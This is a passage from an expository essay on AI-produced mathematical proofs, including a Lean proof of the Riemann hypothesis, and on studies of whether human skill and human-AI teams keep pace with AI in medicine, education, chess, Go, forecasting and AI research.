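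2. **Rule out zeros to the right of the line.** If the zeta function had a zero with real part greater than 1/2, the combined sum would swing too high to fit under the bound.
3. **Use symmetry.** The zeros that matter come in pairs on either side of the line where the real part is 1/2. A zero with real part 0.4 would have a partner at 0.6, which step 2 rules out, so there can't be a zero at 0.4 either.

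To see how step 2 works, suppose the bound is *x*^0.509 and there is a zero with real part 0.6. For *x* near 10¹⁰⁰, the bound is about 10⁵¹, but the zero would cause swings of roughly 10⁶⁰, so the zero cannot exist. Number theorists have long used arguments of this kind, so the mystery is how anyone could prove the bound in step 1.

The proof of the bound uses theta lifts, a standard way of turning one highly symmetric function into another on a different space. It chains together about √*x* of them, or a million when *x* is 10¹². Alpöge describes the argument as a descendant of Stepanov's proof of a version of the Riemann hypothesis in which polynomials replace whole numbers. Stepanov's method depends on repeated zeros. For example, (*t* − 1)³ has a triple zero at *t* = 1, which you can detect by differentiating it. Nobody can differentiate a whole number this way, so each lift imitates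 one repetition of a zero.

That gives readers an idea of the strategy, but it doesn't show that the chain produces a strong enough bound. The existing explanations are all weak on this part. With help from Claude, Codex and Gemini, Rubinstein finished a 164-page guide the day after the release and a 265-page version a day later. The guide shows how the Riemann hypothesis follows from an inequality, (M), which serves as the bound in step 1, and works through the simplest case of the construction in full. It then reduces (M) to thirteen hypotheses stated in classical terms, but doesn't prove any of them outright.

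These thirteen hypotheses are a list of what remains to be explained. The list is valuable progress, because different people can work on different items and know when they have finished. The hypotheses are no reason to doubt the theorem, because the Lean proof uses only the standard axioms.

On 2 December the mathematician Olga Holtz gave a short derivation in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (2026). It builds on the Lean proof, a shortened version of that proof, and Rubinstein's guide. The derivation uses a sum over "inert" primes, which stay prime in a chosen larger number system. If we allow the square root of −1, for example, 5 factors as (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*), but 3 doesn't factor, so 3 is inert. Holtz needs only an average of this sum at the fourth powers (1, 16, 81, 256, ...). Only 1,000 numbers up to a trillion are fourth powers, but the average is still enough to detect any zero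 to the right of the line.

Holtz also puts the remaining estimate into a neater form, but says that the paper doesn't derive the main arithmetic bound. After twelve days, people had several clear accounts of why the bound implies the Riemann hypothesis, but still no readable proof of the bound.

Many people want an explanation of the proof. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of mathematicians crowding into Cambridge's main mathematics lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne, who researches the kind of mathematics that the hard estimate uses. Meanwhile, *Progress toward proving the Extended Riemann Hypothesis* (Cook, 2026) reported on 29 November that there was already progress on a further generalization, which Alpöge had expected the method to reach.

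### From 17 million lines to 76,000

Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and other Anthropic staff used Claude to rewrite the Lean proof in about 76,000 lines, less than 1/200 of its original length, without changing the five theorems it proves. At one second per line, a person could read the new version in 21 hours, compared with 4,720 hours for the original. Rubinstein and Sutherland both checked it within days, and it passed all six kernels that Rubinstein ran.

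Most of the original length was therefore unnecessary, as Alpöge had predicted. But shortening a proof is not the same as understanding it. Sernau's group also posted a "readable" edition, which needed four times as many lines, about 300,000, to make the argument easier to follow. A proof can become shorter for reasons that don't help a reader. For example, Lean has commands that search for routine steps, so an author can replace twenty lines of algebra with one, and the reader no longer sees the algebra.

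Other ways of shortening a proof do help readers. Replacing fifty similar arguments with one general lemma leaves less to read and shows what the fifty cases have in common. Sernau's shortened proof was evidently useful, since Holtz used it to write a human explanation. But people can't tell from the line count alone how much of the reduction came from better ideas.

Tony Zador, in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, argues that people feel they understand a theory when it is small enough to run in their heads. On that view, understanding does depend on compression, but of the ideas rather than the file. Even 76,000 lines are far too many to hold in mind. The three-step outline fits, but only because it treats the hard estimate as a single step.

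A proof can also get longer as people come to understand it. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture, a problem about three-dimensional spaces, in three short papers in 2002 and 2003. Other mathematicians took until 2006 to publish complete accounts, which were several times as long because they filled in steps that Perelman had left out. By that standard, the Riemann proof is not taking unusually long to understand. Readers have had it for two weeks and already have a guide, a map and a much shorter formal proof.

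### Length, new concepts or careless writing?

The cases were difficult for different reasons:

| Result | Length at release | Verification | First simpler version or explanation | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian counterexample | Three polynomials | A quick calculation | Tao's digestion in July | Seeing where the polynomials come from |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis | An algorithm and its proof | Lean proof at release | Within days | A needlessly complicated first proof |
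| Quasi-Riemann hypothesis | 199 pages | Lean proof within days | Within 13 days | Combining two known methods |
| October release as a whole | 722 manuscripts | Lean proofs for 42 per cent of problems after four days | Months for one expert's 13 or so problems | Volume and careless writing |
| Riemann hypothesis | 17 million lines of Lean | Within a day | Partial guide within a day, shorter code within five | The main arithmetic estimate |

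The comprehension gap for the Riemann proof is much smaller than its 17 million lines suggest. Claude's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, finished in eleven days according to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), is nearly as long, although experts have understood Wiles's proof for about thirty years. A Lean proof has to include any background theory that Mathlib lacks, so much of its length may be mathematics that specialists already know. Nobody can say how much smaller the gap is until someone has explained the hard estimate.

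Careless writing caused trouble in October, but it is probably the easiest problem to fix. AI models can already help, as Astra did when it collected the scattered claims for Moshkovitz. One rewrite of a paper also helps every later reader, whereas each reader has to learn a new concept separately.

The concepts are the hardest part to judge. Zador says that, as far as mathematicians can yet tell, the Riemann proof needed no new kind of mathematics. With Claude's help, he sorted the steps of five Lean proofs into 35 fields. The Riemann proof was the broadest, with its steps spread over the equivalent of 12 equally used fields and 29 per cent of the links between steps joining different fields. If that is right, a reader may find each concept in a textbook but still have to learn a dozen subjects to see how they fit together.

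This evidence is suggestive at best. Zador is not a mathematician, and the sorting was automatic, based on the names of files and results. It was rougher for the proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem and Navier–Stokes. Background theory could also make a proof look broader than its central argument is. But the finding fits the other cases. The quasi-Riemann proof joined two methods that specialists knew, and they understood it in two weeks. The Riemann proof joins many more, in a chain of lifts that nobody had used before, and the chain is the part people haven't yet explained.

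People can understand a long proof quickly. Alpöge and Claude's 108-page manuscript gives the six-dimensional sphere a complex structure, meaning a consistent way to describe it with complex numbers. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, another mathematician, Engel, has written a self-contained exposition of it. This example and the quasi-Riemann proof suggest that experts can absorb one or two hundred pages of AI mathematics if they care enough about the result.

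They can't yet do this for hundreds of results at once. If each of the 234 problems that OpenAI claimed to have fully solved took one group of experts 13 days, a single group would need more than eight years, and 100 groups would need about a month. But the groups would need the right specialists, who would also have to prefer explaining OpenAI's proofs to working on something new. So far, specialists have volunteered for the most famous results.

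## Whether human ability is standing still

How quickly specialists absorb AI results depends partly on whether people are gaining or losing skills. The argument that science will fill with claims nobody can audit assumes that human ability grows slowly or not at all. People defend this assumption by claiming that general skills are flat, that experts need longer to reach the frontier of their field, or that using AI erodes skill. General skills are roughly flat, and experts do start their best work later than they used to. Using AI can hold back learning, but it doesn't have to, and some of the world's best Go and chess players have learned from it. No measured gain in human skill comes near the pace of AI progress.

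### Are general skills flat?

The best data on adults' general skills come from a survey by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The OECD's *Adult skills in literacy and numeracy declining or stagnating* (2024) reports that literacy and numeracy fell or stagnated in most member countries over about a decade. The survey tested some 160,000 people aged 16 to 65 in 31 countries, 27 of which had also taken part in the first round. Only Finland and Denmark improved significantly in literacy. The Educator's *Adult literacy skills declining globally* reports that numeracy held up a little better, with average scores rising in eight countries.

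AI is unlikely to have caused this, because the second round of testing ended in 2023, when few people had used a chatbot for long. The averages are also poor evidence about experts. In most countries, literacy fell among the lowest-scoring tenth but rose among the top tenth, and the people who read AI proofs come from the very top of that group. The survey supports the view that general skills are flat, but gives little reason to think that the people who check scientific work are getting worse at doing so.

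### The burden of knowledge

The economist Benjamin Jones gave the standard argument about experts in "The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'" (2009). As knowledge accumulates, each generation has more to learn before it can add anything. People can study longer, which leaves fewer years for research, or they can specialise more narrowly, which makes them depend on teams. Jones found signs of both in American patent records: over time, inventors were older at their first patent, moved between fields less often and worked in larger teams.

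In "Age and Great Invention" (2010), Jones found that Nobel laureates and famous inventors began producing major ideas about eight years later at the end of the twentieth century than at its beginning, and didn't make up for the late start by producing more in later life. A shortage of permanent jobs, for example, can also delay a career, but it wouldn't obviously make inventors specialise more, so Jones's explanation fits the whole pattern better.

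The burden of knowledge makes AI results harder to absorb. The Riemann proof seems to draw on about a dozen subjects, and specialists who have each mastered one or two can follow it only as a team. But the trend Jones measured is a shift of eight years over a century, or about one month later each year, which is too slow to explain why experts have suddenly fallen behind in 2026.

### Doctors before and after AI

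The best-known evidence that AI erodes existing skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems draw a box on the screen around anything suspicious. In 2025 Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues published a study of four Polish centres that had introduced such a system in late 2021 and then used it for some patients but not others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

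*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a study in which doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of unassisted colonoscopies before they had AI and in 22.4 per cent afterwards, a fall of about a fifth. But the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so a change in patients or workload could account for some of the fall. Sánchez therefore treats the result as a signal that needs testing, not as a demonstrated effect.

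A Norwegian trial has since tested it differently. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped. The researchers measured how often the doctors found a polyp (any growth on the bowel wall) at least 5 millimetres across.

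| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they were using it. After both groups stopped, neither was significantly better or worse than at the start. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when their detection rate fell, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The researchers suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary.

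The trial could have missed a small lasting loss, especially among the less experienced doctors, three of whom did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase. It provides better evidence about the experienced doctors. In the Polish study, the odds of finding a growth fell to about 0.73 times their earlier level. The Norwegian estimate for experienced doctors was 0.93, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. A lasting loss as large as the Polish one therefore looks unlikely, although the two studies counted different growths. A temporary loss would still matter, because hospitals that adopt AI will mostly keep using it, and doctors need their own skill to catch the growths it misses.

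### Learning a new skill with AI

These doctors already knew how to find polyps. AI may do more harm to people who are still learning, because they could finish the work without acquiring the skill. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this at Anthropic with 52 programmers. Each had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs using Trio, a code library for running several tasks at once. None of them had used Trio before. Half, chosen at random, could consult an assistant built on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, which could write the whole solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

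The programmers with AI finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be chance. According to Anthropic, those with AI averaged 50 per cent on the quiz, compared with 67 per cent for those without it. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill people most need to check an AI system's work. Shen and Tamkin think the programmers without AI learned more because they ran into more errors and had to fix them themselves.

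Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the AI users into six groups. The 12 who relied on the assistant to write or repair their code averaged about 33 per cent, while the 12 who asked it for explanations, with or without code, averaged about 69 per cent, similar to the people who had no AI. But each group had only two to seven members, and the programmers chose their own approach, so the more curious or able ones may have asked better questions. The quiz also came straight after the task, so it didn't measure what anyone remembered a month later.

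A larger experiment in schools avoids the problem of self-selection, because the researchers decided which kind of AI, if any, each student got. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) studied nearly 1,000 high-school mathematics students in Turkey. The experiment ran over four 90-minute sessions in about fifty classrooms in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some students practised with textbooks and notes, others with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, and a third group with a version that used teachers' input and gave hints instead of answers (Knowledge at Wharton).

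Students who practised with the ordinary chatbot earned practice grades 48 per cent higher than those who practised alone, and students who used the hint-giving one earned grades 127 per cent higher. On a later test without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 per cent lower than those who had practised alone. The students with hints did about as well as those without a chatbot, according to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*. Practice grades were therefore a misleading measure of how much the hints had helped students learn.

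### The wider research on education

Few studies are designed well enough to show what AI does to learning. The November 2026 edition of *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, a review by Stanford's AI Hub for Education, found 52 papers that could test cause and effect, up from 20 in March. Only five of the new studies of students took place in American schools. The March edition (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026) found that students did better while they had AI, but that results were mixed once they worked without it. *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that in the November review, students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work, though neither use helped consistently.

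The Harvard economist David Deming is more optimistic. In January 2026 he could find only a few good studies, and they showed that AI without guidance harmed learning. By November he had read 75, most of them randomised trials. *The education of an AI skeptic* (Deming, 2026) reports that 49 had broadly positive results, 16 were mixed or found no effect, and 10 were negative.

Researchers might have left disappointing results unpublished. To check for this, Deming looked at 14 studies with plans registered in advance. Nine of them (64 per cent) were positive, almost the same share as in the full set. That is reassuring, but with only 14 studies the true share could be anywhere from about 40 to 85 per cent. Registration also doesn't solve the problem of testing students while they still have the AI.

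*39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) gives further reason for caution about favourable summaries. It describes an audit of 39 papers that combine the results of many studies on AI in education. All 39 reached a positive conclusion, and the audit found serious flaws that peer review had missed. The most defensible reading is that AI can improve learning when teachers or designers control how students use it, but nobody has good estimates of how much or for how long.

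### Go players and chess grandmasters

The most encouraging evidence comes from professional players of the board game Go, who were already among the best in the world. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players. In "Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty" (2023), Shin, Kim and colleagues compared 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021 with the moves a superhuman program would have chosen. Professionals made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. They also played more moves that nobody had tried before, and these tended to be better than earlier novel moves.

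Some of this improvement may come from memorisation. Choi, Kang and colleagues analysed about 750,000 professional moves and found the largest improvement early in the game, where players can most easily learn sequences by heart. But memorised openings can't fully explain why players' own new moves got better. From 2017, players could also study with free programs such as Leela Zero, which let them explore any position and see how the program rated the alternatives.

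A chess experiment tested more directly whether people can learn an idea found only in a machine (Schut and colleagues, "Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero," 2025). AlphaZero, another DeepMind program, had taught itself chess without human games. The researchers searched its internal calculations for patterns that distinguished the lines of play it chose from slightly worse ones. They kept a pattern only if another network could learn it from examples and it was largely absent from human games.

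Four top grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated these patterns, studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new positions based on the same patterns. All four chose AlphaZero's moves more often the second time, although nobody had explained the ideas to them in words. There were only four players and no comparison group, so some of the gain could have come from getting used to this kind of puzzle. Still, the experiment is evidence that people can learn at least some of a superhuman system's ideas.

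Mathematics is a harder case than Go. A Go player can have a program rate any move in seconds, and the rules never change. A mathematician reading the Riemann proof can use a proof-checking kernel to test whether a step is valid, but not whether it is the key step in the argument.

### What separates uses that teach from uses that erode

The successful learners did the thinking before they saw the answer. The grandmasters chose a move and then compared it with AlphaZero's. Professional Go players do the same, because they play tournament games alone and can study with a program afterwards. The Turkish students who did worst could get an answer before trying the problem. Deming draws the same distinction from his 75 studies, in which AI works well as a tutor or critic for people who have first thought for themselves.

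Bastani and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that the tool itself makes a difference, because the same underlying model did harm in one form but not in the other. In other studies, it is hard to tell whether a habit affects people or whether different kinds of people pick it up. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports an experiment in which people solved logic puzzles without AI, then with help on request, then without it again. People asked for help more often when they had less to lose by asking. Those who asked did worse once the help was gone, but people who were struggling also had more reason to ask.

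*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) finds a similar pattern among 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, between 2018 and 2025. A practice style that suggests reliance on AI was associated with slower improvement among ordinary users, but not among those who had qualified for elite contests. Among newer users who reached a leading university contest, moving towards that style was associated with better performance without AI. The paper's explanation is that qualifying contests ban AI, so they select people who used AI to practise better rather than as a substitute for practice.

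Tests without AI also have a simpler use, which is to show how much students have learned. Deming describes a course at Brown University where students averaged 96 per cent on a take-home exam whose rules banned AI. The professor then held the final in person, and the average was 49 per cent. Without the second exam, the professor and perhaps the students would not have known how little the class had learned.

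For someone reading an AI proof, this suggests asking for specific explanations and then trying to reconstruct the argument. Moshkovitz did something like the first when she asked Astra about the test at the centre of the Unique Games proof. Her questions resemble those of the programmers who scored well, although she drew on a career's knowledge.

### How much must an overseer understand?

*Human-Centric AI Requires a Minimum Viable Level of Human Understanding* (Lin, Ge and colleagues, 2026) gives the pattern in the Turkish schools a name, the "capability-comprehension gap", meaning the distance between what people achieve with AI and what they understand about the task. Unlike the comprehension gap between AI systems and experts, it can affect a single worker on a routine job. Because the AI system supplies the intermediate steps, the worker stops working them out and starts accepting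 answers that sound right. Nobody notices the gap until something goes wrong and the worker has to find out which assumption failed.

Lin and colleagues propose a minimum, the Cognitive Integrity Threshold, for anyone who has to oversee an AI system. Such a person must be able to:

- find faults in an answer that looks plausible;
- rebuild the reasoning without the AI system when time is short;
- recognise when the task has gone beyond safe limits, and stop it or call for help.

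They hold that strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in another. The standard is lower than being able to do the whole job by hand. A programmer wouldn't need to remember exact syntax but would need to know how the program could fail. Employers could test this by planting a bug in code, or an error in a patient's chart, and asking people to find it without AI.

This is a position paper with no new data. Its graph of performance rising while understanding falls is a sketch, and the paper gives no measured threshold for any job. The Turkish experiment supports the claim that people can perform better with AI while learning less, but the paper does not show that oversight collapses suddenly at some level of understanding. Oversight could just as well decline gradually, in which case any minimum level of understanding would depend on how much risk an employer accepts.

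The requirement to rebuild the reasoning also matters less for a formal proof, which a proof assistant's kernel can check, than for medicine or most software, where the overseer has to understand the work to catch the errors.

The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* adds that better AI may weaken oversight by leaving people fewer chances to practise. It recommends regular work without AI, just as pilots regularly fly without autopilot. It also cites simulator studies in which professional pilots made errors about 55 per cent of the time when automation misled them, even though they had the information to catch the system's mistake. Those pilots trusted the system too much, which is a different problem from lost skill, and practice alone may not fix it.

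### Can human gains match the pace of AI?

Professional Go players got better after 2016, but the programs they were learning from improved much faster. In 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, which won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol.

Scientific tests show the same difference. On a set of doctoral-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology, the World Economic Forum article puts human experts at about 65 per cent. The best AI model scored 39 per cent in late 2023 and about 94 per cent by 2026. Nobody has tracked the experts' score over time, but it would have had to rise by almost half in under three years to keep up with the models. The length of tasks that AI can do, as measured by METR, has doubled every four to seven months, and no study of human learning reports anything comparable.

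Even if AI tutors let every mathematician learn twice as fast, that would offset only about one year of growth in AI output that doubled annually. To keep up, mathematicians would have to double their learning speed every year, and experiments that last an afternoon or a term can't show whether anyone could do that.

### Who will train the next experts?

If individuals can't learn fast enough, science needs more people, but it may attract fewer. Jeannot worried that universities would hire fewer doctoral students. Lozano-Robledo (2026), in *What should we tell our students?*, fears that the students themselves will leave. The essay appeared on Tao's blog two days after OpenAI's October release. It quotes a letter from an undergraduate who had wanted an academic career in pure mathematics. The student asked whether there would still be room for passionate people who were not "the brightest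 minds", and whether AI would surpass people at research within five to ten years.

Lozano-Robledo's greatest concern is that mathematics is "about to lose an entire generation of mathematicians", because students who were heading for graduate school a year ago are now considering careers as distant as law. Lozano-Robledo still advises them to carry on. The essay relies on messages from worried students rather than enrolment figures, so it doesn't show how many will act on their fears.

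Better figures may take years to arrive. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that data on AI use mostly record how people apply skills they already have. Experiments can measure whether people are learning new ones, but only on a small scale. Output could therefore look healthy while fewer people were learning to judge it. If a final-year student chooses law over a mathematics doctorate this winter, mathematics would not be short of a person able to read new work until about 2032, when the student would have finished the doctorate.

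## Whether teams of people and AI keep pace with AI alone

People who can't learn fast enough to match AI systems may still improve the systems' work by catching mistakes or supplying ideas the systems lack. Researchers call it complementarity when a human-AI team does better than either the person or the AI alone. This standard is demanding because someone who does better with AI than without it may still do worse than the AI by itself. In most experiments, teams met the standard only when the person was the stronger partner. In chess, teams continued to meet it for years after computers overtook people, but eventually stopped. Evidence from scientific research is harder to interpret because people still choose the problems and often the approach.

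### When a person adds anything

Suppose an AI system answers 95 of 100 questions correctly, and a person would get 70 per cent of any set of them right. If the person replaces ten of the AI's answers, chosen at random, with their own, the score falls from 95 to 92.5 on average, because the AI would have got 9.5 of those ten right and the person gets seven.

The person does better by choosing questions that the AI got wrong. If the ten include three of the AI's five errors, the person and the AI would each get seven of the ten right, and the team would score 95, the same as the AI alone. If they include all five errors, the team would score 97. Ten questions chosen at random would include half an error on average, so the person has to find errors at six times the rate of chance just to match the AI.

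In general, someone who takes over *n* questions from an AI changes the score by *n* × (*p* − *a*), where *p* is the person's accuracy on those questions and *a* is the AI's. A person who is much worse overall can therefore help if they know where the AI is weak. But a better AI leaves less room for improvement. If the AI got 99 of 100 questions right, a person who overrode ten answers and got 70% of them right would lower the score to 97, even if they caught its only error. At that accuracy, they could raise the score only by overriding three answers or fewer, including the error.

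The example assumes that the person is as accurate on the questions the AI gets wrong as on the rest. They will be less accurate on those questions if the same ones tend to be hard for both, and more accurate if they know something the AI doesn't, as a doctor who has examined the patient might.

### What experiments found up to 2023

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper compares different tasks using Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

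| The team compared with | Average effect (*g*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, where that was the person | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better of the two, where that was the AI | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The better of the two, in choosing among fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
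| The better of the two, in creating something | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

AI helped people, but on average the experimenters would have got better results by leaving the task to whichever partner was stronger.

In one set of experiments, people working with an AI outperformed the AI alone only on the task where people were already better than it. They judged whether hotel reviews were fake or genuine and identified birds in photographs, with the same kind of AI help each time. The AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time on both tasks. People judged 55 per cent of the reviews correctly on their own and 69 per cent with the AI's help. For the birds, their accuracy was 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI.

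The people judging reviews had something to contribute. If their errors were independent of the AI's, at least one partner would have judged 88 per cent of the reviews correctly. The team did much worse because people couldn't tell which of the AI's answers to override.

Showing people an explanation of the AI's answer, or its level of confidence, made no significant difference on average. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, the person made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned the person and the AI separate parts of the work in advance. Their average result was positive, but too uncertain to show whether dividing the work helps.

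The meta-analysis includes only tasks that the person and the AI could each attempt alone, so it doesn't cover any scientific work that neither could do without the other. Most of the experiments predate capable language models, and results varied widely across experiments.

### Doctors with language models

Later trials in medicine tested language models, with similar results. Goh, Gallo and colleagues, in "Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning" (2024), gave 50 American doctors written cases to diagnose. Half could use GPT-4 in addition to their usual reference sources. Their median score was 76 per cent, against 74 per cent for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who didn't have it, and so also did much better than the doctors who did.

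In a 2025 trial by the same group, 92 doctors decided how to treat patients. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it, but about the same as GPT-4 alone, so the doctors added nothing measurable to the AI's advice. Either they had learned to use that advice, or the task suited the AI better. Both trials used written cases, so the doctors couldn't notice anything about a patient that the text left out.

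In "Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence" (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues showed radiologists an AI system's predictions about chest X-rays, but this didn't make the radiologists more accurate on average. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own view, although both came from the same image. The researchers concluded that hospitals should usually give a case either to a radiologist or to the AI, and only rarely to a radiologist with AI help.

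Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Swedish breast screening. In a large trial there, an AI system rated the risk of each mammogram, and only the high-risk ones went to two readers. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues reported in 2025 that, among some 106,000 women, screening with AI found 29 per cent more cancers than ordinary screening and reduced the radiologists' reading by 44 per cent. This is good evidence that people and AI do better than people alone. But the trial had no group screened by AI alone, so it can't show whether the human readers improved on the AI.

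### Twenty years of chess teams

Chess offers the longest record of people working with machines that could beat them. In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov. A year later Kasparov played a match against Veselin Topalov in which both could consult a chess program. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier, but this match ended 3–3. In "The Chess Master and the Computer" (2010), Kasparov explained that the programs had cancelled out his advantage in calculating moves.

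In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament, which any combination of people and computers could enter. By Kasparov's account, teams beat even the strongest machines. The winners were two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, with three computers. They were much weaker players than the grandmasters they beat, but skilled at getting their programs to look deeply into particular positions. They couldn't play better moves than the programs, but they knew where to look for the programs' errors. Kasparov concluded that a good method of working with the machine mattered more than strength at chess.

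The advantage didn't last. A team still won a large freestyle tournament in 2014, but by 2017 programs playing alone were finishing ahead of the best teams. The strongest programs are now rated more than 600 points above the best human players. With a 600-point gap, the weaker side can expect to score about 3 points in 100 games, but the comparison is rough because people and programs rarely play each other. A person who changes such a program's move will almost always make it worse.

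In correspondence chess, players have days to choose each move and may use any program. Nearly all the games in recent world championship finals have ended in draws. Since two good programs playing without people would probably draw too, the results can't show whether the players add a little or nothing.

People therefore remained useful in chess for somewhat less than twenty years after Deep Blue, and their role shifted from choosing moves to directing the machines. Science could follow the same course much faster, because AI models are improving quickly in many subjects at once. It could also differ, because people have to decide which scientific questions are worth answering, whereas the goal in chess is already agreed.

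### Forecasters and bots

People and AI are currently about equal at forecasting. AFP's "Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future" (2026) reports that AI systems took the top two places in September's Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines. No AI had won it before. Metaculus, the forecasting website that runs the cup, also compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on questions from May to August 2026. Ben Wilson's "FutureEval Summer 2026 Results" gives the professionals a lead of 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. In spring 2025 they led by about 20 points.

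Two equally good forecasters can often do better together, even if neither knows when the other is wrong. Suppose a person and a bot forecast two events, and both events happen. The person gave the first a 90 per cent chance and the second 60 per cent, while the bot gave the first 60 per cent and the second 90. A common way to score a forecast is to square its distance from the truth, so lower is better. Each forecaster scores 0.01 on one event and 0.16 on the other, an average of 0.085. Averaging their forecasts gives 75 per cent for both events and a better score of 0.0625.

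Averaging the forecasts of people and bots has no benefit if both make the same mistakes, and it usually does harm if one is much worse than the other. People and bots are therefore worth combining when they tie, but Wilson's comparison doesn't show what a mixed team would have scored.

In an older experiment, "Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd" (2024), Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues gave GPT-4 and Claude 2 the median human forecast for each question. This improved the models' accuracy by 17 to 28 per cent, but averaging the human and machine forecasts worked better. Those models are now far out of date, so the experiment is better evidence about how to combine forecasts than about how much people can still add.

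### Who should choose the experiments?

AI research offers a test closer to science. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) compared people with AI models at deciding which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. Each project had a "Researcher", who could be a person or a model, and a "Coder", which was always the model Claude Opus 4.8. The Researcher described an experiment in words, and the Coder wrote the program, ran it and reported the result. The human Researchers were experts who had no AI help in designing experiments. Because human and AI Researchers directed the same Coder, the benchmark can isolate what the Researcher contributes.

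Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At least two experts attempted each of the eight tasks, with up to 40 hours of computing on one powerful chip. The best attempt on each task was the standard for comparison. If an expert needed 40 hours to reach a score that a model reached in 20, the model was twice as efficient. On this measure, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost. The efficiency of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

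The models' advantage over the experts is more in speed than in the quality of the final result. Their final scores relative to the experts' have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no acceleration. Each task also had a fixed problem and quick, reliable feedback, which suits a model that can try many things.

Because of the rule against AI help, Jaffe and Sherburn didn't test the team that a laboratory would probably form, in which an expert discusses each experiment with a model before choosing. Such an expert could match the model by adopting its plan. To do better, the expert would have to recognise when the plan was poor, the same problem that the people judging hotel reviews failed to solve.

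Models do less well when they have to invent a new method. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether AI agents could independently find a training technique as good as one in a recent human paper that the models had never seen. After experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing, the agents' best attempt achieved 15 per cent of the human technique's improvement. The test has covered only one technique so far, so it can't show how often people would do better than the agents. But it suggests that people can still contribute new ideas even where models are already better at refining existing ones.

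### What the AI companies report

AI companies have also published figures on their own research that show where agents still need people. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers tasks that its researchers handed to AI agents. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated share that agents completed without anyone stepping in rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent.

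The agents' success depended heavily on the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* that agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

Part of the improvement may have come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over to the AI, since the mix of tasks changed between March and October. That would be a human contribution, because choosing what to delegate requires the same knowledge of the AI's weaknesses as choosing what to override.

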